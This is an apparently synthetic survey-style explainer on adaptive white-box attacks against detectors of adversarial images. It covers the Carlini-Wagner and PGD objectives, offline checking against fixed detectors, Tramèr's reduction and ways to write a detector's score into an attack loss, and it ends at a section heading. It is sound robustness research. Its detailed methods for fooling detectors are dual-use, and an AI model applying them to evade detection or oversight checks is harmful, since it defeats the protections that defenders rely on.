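# Adaptive white-box attacks on detectors of adversarial examples, and what randomising the detector changes

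## Classifiers, detectors and the Carlini-Wagner attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. A detector of adversarial examples is a rule or model that runs beside the classifier and is meant to reject such inputs before anyone acts on the label. Most research concerns images, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier label a truck as an airplane. Some detectors always give the same result for the same image, while others use new random values for each image. The hardest test for either kind is an adaptive white-box attack, in which an attacker who knows the detector's structure and parameters searches for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. This search often starts from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University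 of California, Berkeley, published in 2016.

### Logits, targets and distortion

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1: one brightness value per pixel, or three per pixel in a colour picture. A neural network turns this list into one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits, and Z(x)ᵢ stands for the logit of class i on image x. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

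F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. The exponential turns modest gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities, so a class whose logit is 3 higher than another's has about twenty times its probability.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the classifier must output a particular wrong label t that the attacker chose beforehand.

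The attacker also has to keep the change small, and researchers usually measure its size, the distortion, with one of two norms. L2 is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value. If an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of a small greyscale image by 0.01, the L-infinity distortion is 0.01 and the L2 distortion is 0.28. Shifting one pixel by 0.28 gives the same L2 distortion, but an L-infinity distortion 28 times as large. Neither norm matches human perception exactly. Papers often write L-infinity limits on the 0-to-255 scale of stored images, so 8/255 means about 0.031.

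Three datasets recur in the literature. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. All three are largely solved when there is no attacker. MNIST classifiers passed 99% accuracy long ago, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists best accuracies of 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

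### Why researchers turned to detection

The first defences tried to make the classifier label adversarial examples correctly. One of the most promising was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network outputs. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks with their new method and succeeded on every image they tried.

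Detection looked like an easier goal. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) noted that nobody knew an effective countermeasure to the new attack, and proposed attaching a small detector network to the classifier's inner layers. They reasoned that even if the system could not recover the right label, an alarm would let a semi-autonomous machine switch off its autonomy and call for a human.

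Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly, and that a statistical test can in principle detect any such difference. This argument does not establish how large the difference is or whether it is detectable in a single image. Their test needed batches of around 50 inputs. When Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test on images from their stronger attack, the test found no significant difference with 100 MNIST images, or even with 10,000 from CIFAR-10.

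Correct classification has improved since. The best CIFAR-10 network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) kept 45.8% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The most robust model in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison keeps 75.28% under the same limit, but this robustness reduces its accuracy on unaltered images to 93.6%, about six points below that of the best undefended model. A working detector would still be useful, because the model misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack.

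### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly every detector computes a score s(x) that should be high for adversarial inputs, and rejects x when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The defender chooses τ, usually from the scores of ordinary images. For example, *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) sets its detector's threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of unaltered images, separately for each predicted class. By design, this rejects about 5% of unaltered images, and the measured rate on fresh test images was between 5.1% and 5.6%.

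The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly rejects. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. In an invented example, five ordinary images have scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and five adversarial images have scores of 0.25, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90.

| Threshold | Adversarial images rejected | True positive rate | Ordinary images rejected | False positive rate |
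|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.22 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarises the detector's performance in one number. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) interpret the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive (here, an adversarial image) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. It therefore equals the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, with ties counted as half, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes. In the example, the adversarial image scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs of one adversarial and one ordinary image, so the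 AUC is 80%, compared with 50% for a detector that guesses.

Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures, because a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate when 99 inputs in 100 are ordinary. The AUC can also mislead, because it averages over thresholds that no defender would use. Under an L2 attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner, the detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far had an AUC of 64.5% on CIFAR-10, above the 50% expected from guessing. At a 5% false positive rate, however, it caught only 2.7% of the adversarial images, while rejecting images at random at the same rate would catch about 5%.

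### Three kinds of attacker

A detection rate means little unless we also know what information the attacker had. In their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner distinguished three types of attacker by how much they knew, and later work has largely used the same categories.

The zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. Any useful detector should catch such attacks, but the result depends heavily on which attack is used. The detector of Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of the images from two simple, older attacks. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which were made without trying to evade the detector, and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary images.

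The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters, and tries to fool classifier and detector together. This is the adaptive white-box attacker.

The limited-knowledge attacker falls between the two, knowing the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, creates adversarial examples against it, and uses them on the real detector. This often works because adversarial examples for one network tend to fool others too, a property called transferability. To imitate this attacker, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half, trained a copy of one of Grosse and colleagues' detectors on each half, attacked the first copy and tried the results on the second. The attack succeeded 98% of the time.

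The order of the tests follows from the definitions. If the unaware attacker already succeeds, no extra knowledge is needed, and if the fully informed attacker fails with the best possible attack, a less informed one will fail too. One objection is that the perfect-knowledge attacker is unrealistic. Metzen and colleagues pointed out that a deployed system often has to show users its labels but can keep the detector's verdict internal. The 98% transfer rate weakens this objection, at least for that detector on MNIST, because it means that hiding the parameters gave almost no protection.

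### Deriving the Carlini-Wagner objective

The attacker starts with an image x and a target label t, and wants the closest image x′ that the classifier labels t:

minimise the distance between x and x′, subject to C(x′) = t and every pixel of x′ lying between 0 and 1

Here C(x′) is the label that the classifier outputs. Gradient descent, which improves a guess by repeatedly stepping in the direction that lowers some quantity fastest, cannot use the condition C(x′) = t as it stands. A label jumps from one class to another and has no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with a smooth stand-in, the gap between the largest other logit and the target's logit:

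gap(x′) = max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ

The gap is positive while some other class is ahead and negative once the target leads. The next step moves the condition into the quantity to minimise, with a weight c > 0 that sets how much the label matters relative to the distance. With squared L2 distance, and a floor of −κ under the gap, the objective becomes:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max(gap(x′), −κ)

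Carlini and Wagner kept each pixel value between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w without constraints.

The constant κ (kappa) sets how confidently the classifier should give the wrong answer. In a hypothetical example, a classifier has three classes, and the attack tries to make it label an image of a cat as "dog".

| Image | Cat logit | Dog logit | Ship logit | Probability of dog | Gap | Loss ℓ if κ = 0 | Loss ℓ if κ = 2 |
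|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Just past the boundary | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 52% | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Well past the boundary | 2.4 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 86% | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |

With κ = 0, the loss stops falling as soon as dog has the highest score. After that, only the distance term has a gradient, and it pulls the image back towards the original, so the search settles just past the boundary. With κ = 2, the loss keeps falling until dog's score is 2 above the next highest. The resulting image is more distorted, but it is more likely to fool a second network that the attacker cannot inspect.

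The same example shows what c does. Suppose the image just past the boundary lies at a squared distance of 0.25 from the original, and κ = 0. If c is 0.05, the unchanged cat image has a loss of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, which is less than the 0.25 for the image past the boundary, so the attack leaves the cat unchanged. If c is 1, the unchanged image has a loss of 3, and the image past the boundary is clearly better. If c is very large, the first steps are directed almost entirely at changing the label, with little weight on distance, and the search ends at an adversarial example further from the original than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but with growing distortion.

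No single value of c suits every image, so the attack searches for one by binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each to look for the smallest c that still produced the target label. In 70% of cases, the distortion at that value was within 5% of the lowest they found with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

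### Why the loss uses logits

A loss could also compare probabilities, and the choice strongly affects how often the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses on MNIST. With randomly chosen targets, attacks using three losses computed directly on probabilities found an adversarial example for only 44% to 55% of images, while attacks using the logit gap found one for every image.

The reason is that a single constant c has to balance the loss against the distance throughout the search. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial counterpart, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so the loss has a similar slope all the way and one value of c can work. The target's probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat around the original image and steep near the boundary. For a loss with this behaviour, Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of 2⁻²⁰ at the original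 and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, which is about half a million times steeper. A c large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large near the adversarial example.

Defensive distillation made this problem extreme, which accounted for much of its apparent strength. It trains the network in a way that makes the logits roughly a hundred times larger. In the example above, cat would have a logit of 500 and dog 200, so the probability of dog would be about 10⁻¹³⁰. 32-bit arithmetic rounds both that probability and its slope to exactly zero. Several earlier attacks relied on that slope and stopped, even though the logits still had a usable one.

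Against undefended networks, the final L2 attack with random target classes succeeded on every test image, with a mean distortion of 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. The changes to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images were too small for people to see.

### Projected gradient descent

The Carlini-Wagner attack asks how far away the nearest adversarial example is. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, asks whether there is one within a given distance. The attacker fixes a distortion limit ε and searches inside it for the image with the lowest loss for the target label:

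xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − α · ∇L(xₖ))

L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any image outside the permitted region to the nearest point in that region. For an L-infinity limit, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. With this limit, attackers commonly use only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moves by the same amount at each step. An untargeted attack instead increases the loss for the correct label.

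Mądry and colleagues made PGD a standard test. They used perturbation limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and started from a random point within the limit because gradient descent can get stuck near a poor solution. On five images from each dataset, they restarted the search 100,000 times per image. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that simple gradient methods will seldom find a much stronger attack. A longer search still helped, reducing their MNIST network's accuracy from 93.2% with one run of 40 steps to 89.3% with twenty runs of 100 steps.

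Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why the fixed limit on distance makes the search easier. The inputs within the limit form a simple, convex set, so the attack can project onto it exactly, and the more difficult condition on the label becomes the objective. This leaves no weight c to tune, but a detector adds a second difficult condition, which brings a weight back.

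An attack's loss and its search method are separate choices. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which left their CIFAR-10 network with 46.8% accuracy, close to the 45.8% under the usual cross-entropy loss. A "CW" attack in a paper may therefore be the full search for the smallest distortion, or only the Carlini-Wagner loss used within a fixed distortion limit.

PGD gives a success rate at a stated distortion limit, while the Carlini-Wagner attack gives a distance for each image. Either can make a defence look stronger than it is, because a better search might find adversarial examples that it missed. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that different smallest-distortion attacks, and even different settings of the same one, can return different distances for the same image. A measured distance is therefore an upper limit on the smallest distance at which an attack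 could succeed.

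## Why a fixed detector can be treated as part of the classifier

A classifier gives every image one label, and a fixed detector either accepts or rejects every image. Together they form a single function that returns either a label or "reject", and always returns the same answer for the same image. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) defines a detector this way, as a classifier with one extra output.

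Combining a fixed detector and the classifier into one function with an extra "reject" label changes the attacker's problem very little. The attacker still searches near a clean image for a point with a wrong label, but that label must now be something other than "reject". The combined function is also known to the attacker, so the same gradient methods apply. Adding a detector never makes the search easier, because it only removes points that would have fooled the classifier alone. How much harder the search becomes depends on how many points the detector removes, and removing many usually means rejecting more ordinary images too.

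Under Tramèr's definition, the combined function is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, returns either the correct label or a rejection. Rejecting x counts as a failure, since otherwise a detector that rejected everything would score perfectly. The detector may accept an altered image that still gets the correct label, since it does no harm. The function's robust accuracy with detection is the share of clean images on which it is robust.

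### Checking and optimising

When a detector is fixed, an informed attacker can run any image through a private copy of the system and know for certain how the real system will respond. If the detector's score also varies smoothly with the pixels, the attacker can follow its gradient towards images that the detector accepts.

Checking requires only a working copy of the detector, so it works even on one with no usable gradient, such as a detector that rounds or counts. However, a failed check gives the attacker little information about what to try next. Following the gradient requires a differentiable score or a good approximation to one, but each step builds on the last. Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, describe both methods and point out that a detector built as an extra output of the network is open to the more direct method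 of following the gradient.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they studied by optimising a loss that included fooling the detector. They also found that the most obvious loss often failed, which made a detector look much more robust than it was. An attacker with access to a gradient can therefore still fail by choosing a poor loss.

### How many attempts offline checking takes

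Fisher and colleagues consider a fixed detector that catches 99.9% of adversarial images. The attacker generates a few thousand unrelated adversarial images, runs them all through the private copy, discards those that the detector catches and sends the rest to the real system. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

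With 3,000 attempts, the probability that at least one image passes the detector is 95%, and on average three pass. The same formula gives the number of attempts needed against better or worse detectors.

| Share of attempts that the detector catches | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

If the miss rate is cut tenfold, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, but each attempt takes little compute. In the ImageNet experiments of Fisher and colleagues, a simple iterative attack usually reached 70% confidence in the target class within 3 to 10 gradient steps. At that rate, 3,000 attempts take at most about 30,000 steps, whereas Carlini and Wagner's original search could take 200,000 steps on a single image.

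The 99.9% detection rate applies to all the images the attacker generates, but the attacker sends only those that have already passed a copy of the detector, and the deployed detector accepts every one. An attacker without a copy would have to send about 1,000 images to the real system for each success, and the defender would probably notice the 999 alarms. A successful image also keeps working until the defender changes the system, so the attacker can reuse it or share it.

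The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose, as an invented extreme case, that a detector misses every attack that starts from one photograph in a thousand and catches all others. Its average detection rate is still 99.9%. An attacker who tries 3,000 different photographs again has a 95% chance of success, but one who makes 3,000 attempts on a single photograph has only a 0.1% chance. The argument therefore applies best to an attacker who does not mind which image gets through, such as someone trying to slip any one of many prohibited pictures past a filter. It is much weaker for someone who needs a particular photograph to receive a particular label, and who therefore has more to gain from using the gradient.

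An attacker who checks images offline may still succeed against a detector that caught every test image. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of catching all of 1,000 independent test images. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts of the same kind would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that no deterministic detector with less than perfect accuracy is sufficient against a fully informed attacker. They propose drawing detectors at random from a large bank for each input, so that an adversarial example that passes offline is no longer guaranteed to pass online.

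### What the argument does not prove

The combined function gives the attacker a well-defined problem, but the problem has no solution if no image within ε of a clean image is both accepted and wrongly labelled. The offline argument excludes this case by assuming a miss rate above zero. A detector is therefore not breakable merely because it is fixed.

There may also be solutions that no realistic attacker can find. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) cites a 2020 construction by Garg and colleagues that uses digital signatures to produce classifiers that resist every attacker with realistic computing power, on tasks where no classifier could resist an attacker with unlimited computing power. The tasks are specially constructed, and nobody has shown that photographs offer similar protection.

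Gluch and colleagues also prove that, when attackers may submit any input, every learnable classification task has either a single attack that fools all weaker defenders or a defence that withstands all weaker attackers. Here, "weaker" means having roughly the square root of the other side's computing resources. The defence publishes its model and its rule for flagging inputs, and keeps only a random string private. The theorem does not establish which case applies to recognising trucks and airplanes.

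### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

For small changes to images, Tramèr shows how much a robust detector would have to achieve. He proves that anyone who has a detector that is robust at distance ε can use it to build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance ε/2 on at least as many images. Its accuracy on unaltered images is at least as high as the detector's. Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the new classifier works as follows:

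1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any image within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

In a toy example, inputs are points on a line, with a clean cat at 0 and a clean dog at 2.5. The detector accepts points within 0.3 of either, labels them correctly, and rejects all others. It is robust at ε = 2 because the nearest point to the cat that it accepts as a dog is at 2.2. If the attacker moves the cat by ε/2, to 1.0, the detector rejects this point, so the new classifier searches from 0 to 2.0, finds accepted points only near 0 and answers "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 1.25, the search covers 0.25 to 2.25, which includes accepted points of both kinds, and the answer may be wrong.

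The proof considers how the new classifier could go wrong. Let x be a clean image, let x̂ be within ε/2 of it, and suppose that the classifier gives x̂ a wrong label. If the label came from x̂ itself, the detector accepted a wrongly labelled image within ε/2 of x. If it came from another image x′ found in the search, the triangle inequality gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the detector accepted a wrongly labelled image within ε of x. The remaining possibility is that the label was random because the detector rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂. But x is itself within ε/2 of x̂, so the detector rejected a clean image, which counts as a failure. In every case the detector was not robust on x at distance ε. The classifier can therefore fail only on images where the detector already fails.

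Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. For example, suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips two bits of 000, the receiver gets a string such as 110. The receiver can tell there is an error because 110 is not a valid message, but choosing the nearest valid message gives 111, which is wrong. If noise flips only one bit, the nearest valid message is still 000. Clean images correspond to valid messages, and the attacker's changes correspond to noise.

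The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, the defender builds a detector that rejects x̂ whenever some image within ε/2 of x̂ gets a different label. In the toy example, a classifier that switches from cat to dog at 1.25 becomes a detector that rejects everything between 0.25 and 2.25. This detector is robust at ε. Suppose it accepts x̂ with a wrong label, and x̂ is within ε of a clean image x. The classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x̂ and x. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x.

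The reverse construction lowers accuracy on unaltered images to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector also rejects unaltered images that lie close to a decision boundary. The construction would extend the robust accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison from perturbations of 8/255 to 16/255, but accuracy on unaltered images would fall from 93.6% to about 75%.

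The two theorems imply that the option to reject doubles the distance over which a classifier can be robust, if computing time is unlimited. Both constructions require an exhaustive search around each image, which is intractable for a neural network. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested a faster approximation, a short PGD search for a differently labelled image within 2/255. On CIFAR-10 with attacks up to 8/255, an adversarially trained network (one trained on adversarial examples) had 44.8% robust accuracy without rejection and 63.4% with it. However, when they compared attack losses on an adversarially trained network with rejection, the strongest loss reduced robust accuracy to 45.8%. The practical gain may therefore be much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

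### Testing published claims against the theorem

Researchers can use the theorem to judge whether a detection result is plausible. Suppose one defence claims 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 without rejection, and another claims 90% at 8/255 with rejection. In 2022 the best known classifier trained without extra data had about 79% accuracy at 4/255, so most researchers would have doubted the first claim. The second claim implies the first if we ignore how much computation is needed, even though it sounds less remarkable.

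Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. He chose ones that reported enough to calculate a robust accuracy, which excluded any that gave only an AUC. Where a paper reported error rates, he used the bound

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error rate on clean images)

One CIFAR-10 detector, by Raghuram and colleagues (2021), had error rates of at most 20%, 19% and 5%. Subtracting these from 100% gives a lower bound of 56%. Some images count towards more than one of these errors, so the bound tends to understate what a paper claimed.

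For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier more robust than the best one he used for comparison. His CIFAR-10 comparisons covered eight detectors: those by Raghuram et al., Ma and Liu (2019), Roth et al. (2019), Lee et al. (2018), Li et al. (2019), Yin et al. (2020), Feinman et al. (2017) and Miller et al. (2019).

| Detector | Distance claimed | Robust accuracy with detection | Half that distance | Best classifier there in 2022 |
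|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | L-infinity 4/255 | at least 96% | 2/255 | 85% |
| Roth | L-infinity 8/255 | at least 66% | 4/255 | 79% |
| Lee | L-infinity 20/255 | at least 81% | 10/255 | 59% |
| Li | L-infinity 26/255 | at least 80% | 13/255 | 44% |
| Yin | L2 1.7 | at least 90% | 0.85 | 66% |
| Feinman | L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 1.35 | 36% |
| Miller | L2 2.9 | at least 75% | 1.45 | 30% |
| Raghuram | L2 4.0 | at least 56% | 2.0 | 10% |

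The detector by Miller and colleagues, for example, implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Only two detectors implied lower accuracy than the best known classifier. One was by Roth and colleagues, and the other was an ImageNet detector by Jha and colleagues (2019), with 30% against 55%. This means only that their claims would not require a breakthrough, not that the detectors are robust. Among the detectors that implied higher accuracy, one ImageNet detector did so by just 7% to 5%.

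On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues allowed L2 changes of up to 8.9. Tramèr notes that this is much more than the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with this limit can usually replace the image with a real image of another digit, which no detector should reject. The claimed 74% robust accuracy therefore almost certainly results from a weak attack.

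Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and Tramèr treated the results as estimates of the worst case. A fair objection is that some of the results may never have been meant as worst-case estimates. But then those detection rates don't show how the detectors would perform against an attacker who knows about the detector.

Classifiers have become more robust since 2022, but several of these claims still imply more robustness than any model in Bunzel's comparison has. The best model there has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. Robust accuracy cannot rise when the attacker is allowed larger changes, so no model there can exceed 75.28% at 10/255 or 13/255, where the detectors of Lee and Li imply 81% and 80%. Ma and Liu's detector implies at least 96% robust accuracy at 2/255, but the most accurate model in the comparison reaches only about 95.2% on unaltered images.

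In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues used tens of millions of generated training images and reported 86.06% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.5. This is still below the 90% at 0.85 implied by the detector of Yin and colleagues. It does not settle the Miller comparison, because 0.5 is only about a third of 1.45 and robust accuracy can fall steeply between those distances.

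Smaller gaps between the accuracy a detector implies and the accuracy classifiers achieve may have closed. One detector's results implied 68% accuracy on ImageNet under changes of 1/255, while Tramèr's classifiers, which dated from 2019, reached 55%. The ten most robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison average 77.9% on unaltered images, so 68% under such a small change no longer looks implausible.

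Anyone using the test today needs a current baseline. In 2023, Palumbo and colleagues checked a defence with 73.9% robust accuracy at 8/255 against the 79% ceiling from 2022. That ceiling may now be considerably higher, because the best model in Bunzel's comparison must be at least as accurate at 4/255 as at 8/255, and may be much more accurate.

### Detectors with proofs

The results above come from running attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to a particular image, up to a given size, can get a wrong label accepted. The proof holds regardless of how much the attacker knows or how many attempts they check offline.

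In Tramèr's comparison, a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) had 37% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) had 39% at 4/255, half the distance. When both distances were doubled, robust accuracy was 32% for the detector and 33% for the classifier. The detector runs efficiently, and its robust accuracy is within two points of what the theorem would predict from the classifier.

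Tramèr takes this close match as support for the factor of two, but adds that the reduction is less meaningful for certified defences. With unlimited time, a defender could certify any robust classifier by checking every point around an image, so an inefficient classifier with a better certificate would not be surprising.

These results also show that a fixed detector can withstand a fully informed attack on some images. For 37% of the test images, provably no perturbation within 8/255 could succeed. The remaining 63% had no such guarantee, and an attacker free to choose the starting image would concentrate on those.

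### Computation, patches and randomness

The theorem would be less useful as a test if extra computation could make classifiers much more robust. The classifier that Tramèr constructs needs no more training data than the detector, but it may need an enormous amount of computation for each image. He argues that robust classifiers are probably not limited by computation. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new images, which seems to require more data. In a 2022 evaluation that Gluch and colleagues cite, Croce and colleagues found evidence consistent with this. They tested defences that do extra computation on each incoming image, and none improved on fixed defences under adaptive attack.

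Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, proved that detecting adversarial inputs and answering them correctly are equivalent goals for classification, but not for generative tasks, where an input can have many correct outputs. In later work with Struss, they constructed a generative task where, under cryptographic assumptions, computing after seeing the input provably outperforms every fixed model of limited size. Neither result gives an image classifier a way to gain robustness from extra computation, so Tramèr's test remains reasonable for the detectors he surveyed.

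The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. L2 and L-infinity do, but the usual measure for adversarial patches, where the attacker repaints one connected area of the image, does not. A small patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right are each a small change, but together they count as a large one, because a single patch covering both would span most of the image. The theorem therefore gives no upper bound for patch detectors.

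Tramèr states his theorems for fixed functions and says, without writing out the proof, that they extend easily to randomised ones. If they do, a randomised detector robust at distance ε would also imply an inefficient classifier robust at ε/2, and surprisingly high robustness claims for such a detector would need the same check. He leaves open whether randomness at test time can make a model more robust.

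## Writing the detector's score into the attack objective

To evade a detector by following gradients, an attacker needs a single quantity that falls as an image gets closer to meeting two conditions: the classifier outputs the target label, and the detector accepts the image. The original Carlini-Wagner objective covers only the label. In a talk on their 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner gave a general recipe, which is to add a loss for the detector:

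minimise distance(x, x′) + classifier loss(x′) + detector loss(x′)

The recipe doesn't specify how to turn a detector's decision into a loss. The study's attacks treated some detectors as an extra class, added another detector's score to the loss as a penalty, built a filter into the network as a layer, and evaded one family of detectors by limiting which features of the image could change.

### The detector as an extra class

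Besides their statistical test, Grosse and colleagues proposed a detector that is part of the classifier. They train a network with N classes, create adversarial examples against it, and label them all N + 1. They then train a second network on both the ordinary and adversarial images. When Carlini and Wagner attacked only the first network on MNIST, the second network put 98.5% of the resulting images in the extra class. It labelled half of the remaining 1.5% correctly, so fewer than 1% of the attacks worked.

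An informed attacker can attack the second network directly. The Carlini-Wagner loss compares the target's logit with the largest logit among the other classes, which now include the extra "adversarial" class. If the target's logit is the largest, the image is therefore both mislabelled and accepted. This attack succeeded every time and needed no new loss, only a target chosen from the N ordinary classes. An untargeted attack must also not count the label "adversarial" as a successful misclassification.

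Gong and colleagues (2017) instead left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones. The attacker now has two networks to fool. Carlini and Wagner combined them into a function G with N + 1 outputs:

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for the ordinary classes, i ≤ N

G(x)ᵢ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for the extra class, i = N + 1

Z_F(x) denotes the classifier's logits. Z_D(x) is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector classifies the image as adversarial and negative otherwise.

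G combines the two networks' outputs correctly when the largest class logit, m, is positive. If the detector's logit Z_D is positive, the factor Z_D + 1 is greater than 1, so the extra logit exceeds m and G outputs "adversarial". If Z_D is negative, the factor is less than 1, so the extra logit is below m and G outputs the classifier's label. Therefore, if G assigns an image to the target class, the classifier does too and the detector does not flag it.

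The proof fails if m is negative, because multiplying a negative number by a factor above 1 makes it smaller. The last two rows of this invented example subtract 6 from every class logit, which leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged but reverses G's verdicts.

| Class logits | Detector logit | Extra logit | Detector's verdict | Output of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 × 5 = 7 | Reject | Reject |
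| 2, 5, 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | Accept | Class 2 |
| −4, −1, −5 | 0.4 | 1.4 × (−1) = −1.4 | Reject | Class 2 |
| −4, −1, −5 | −0.3 | 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7 | Accept | Reject |

This can also mislead the search. Suppose the target is class 2. In the first row, the gap between the extra logit and the target's logit is 7 − 5 = 2, which is the detector's logit multiplied by the target's logit, 0.4 × 5. The attack can reduce this product by lowering the detector's logit, as intended, or by lowering the target's logit towards zero. If the target's logit falls below zero but is still the largest class logit, G classifies the image as class 2, which counts as a success, even though the detector still rejects the image.

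Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, ran into a similar problem when they used a version of G to attack a system they had built with one detector per class. The search tended to get stuck with the largest wrong-class logit switching between positive and negative while the detectors still rejected the image. They got a stronger attack from a loss that targets the label until the image is misclassified, and then targets the detectors.

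A simple fix is to set the extra logit to m + Z_D, which exceeds m exactly when the detector's logit is positive, whatever the sign of m. The original formula equals m + m · Z_D, so it also scales the detector's logit by the size of the class logits. Without that scaling, the attacker may need to choose a weight for Z_D.

### Keeping the combined function nearly linear

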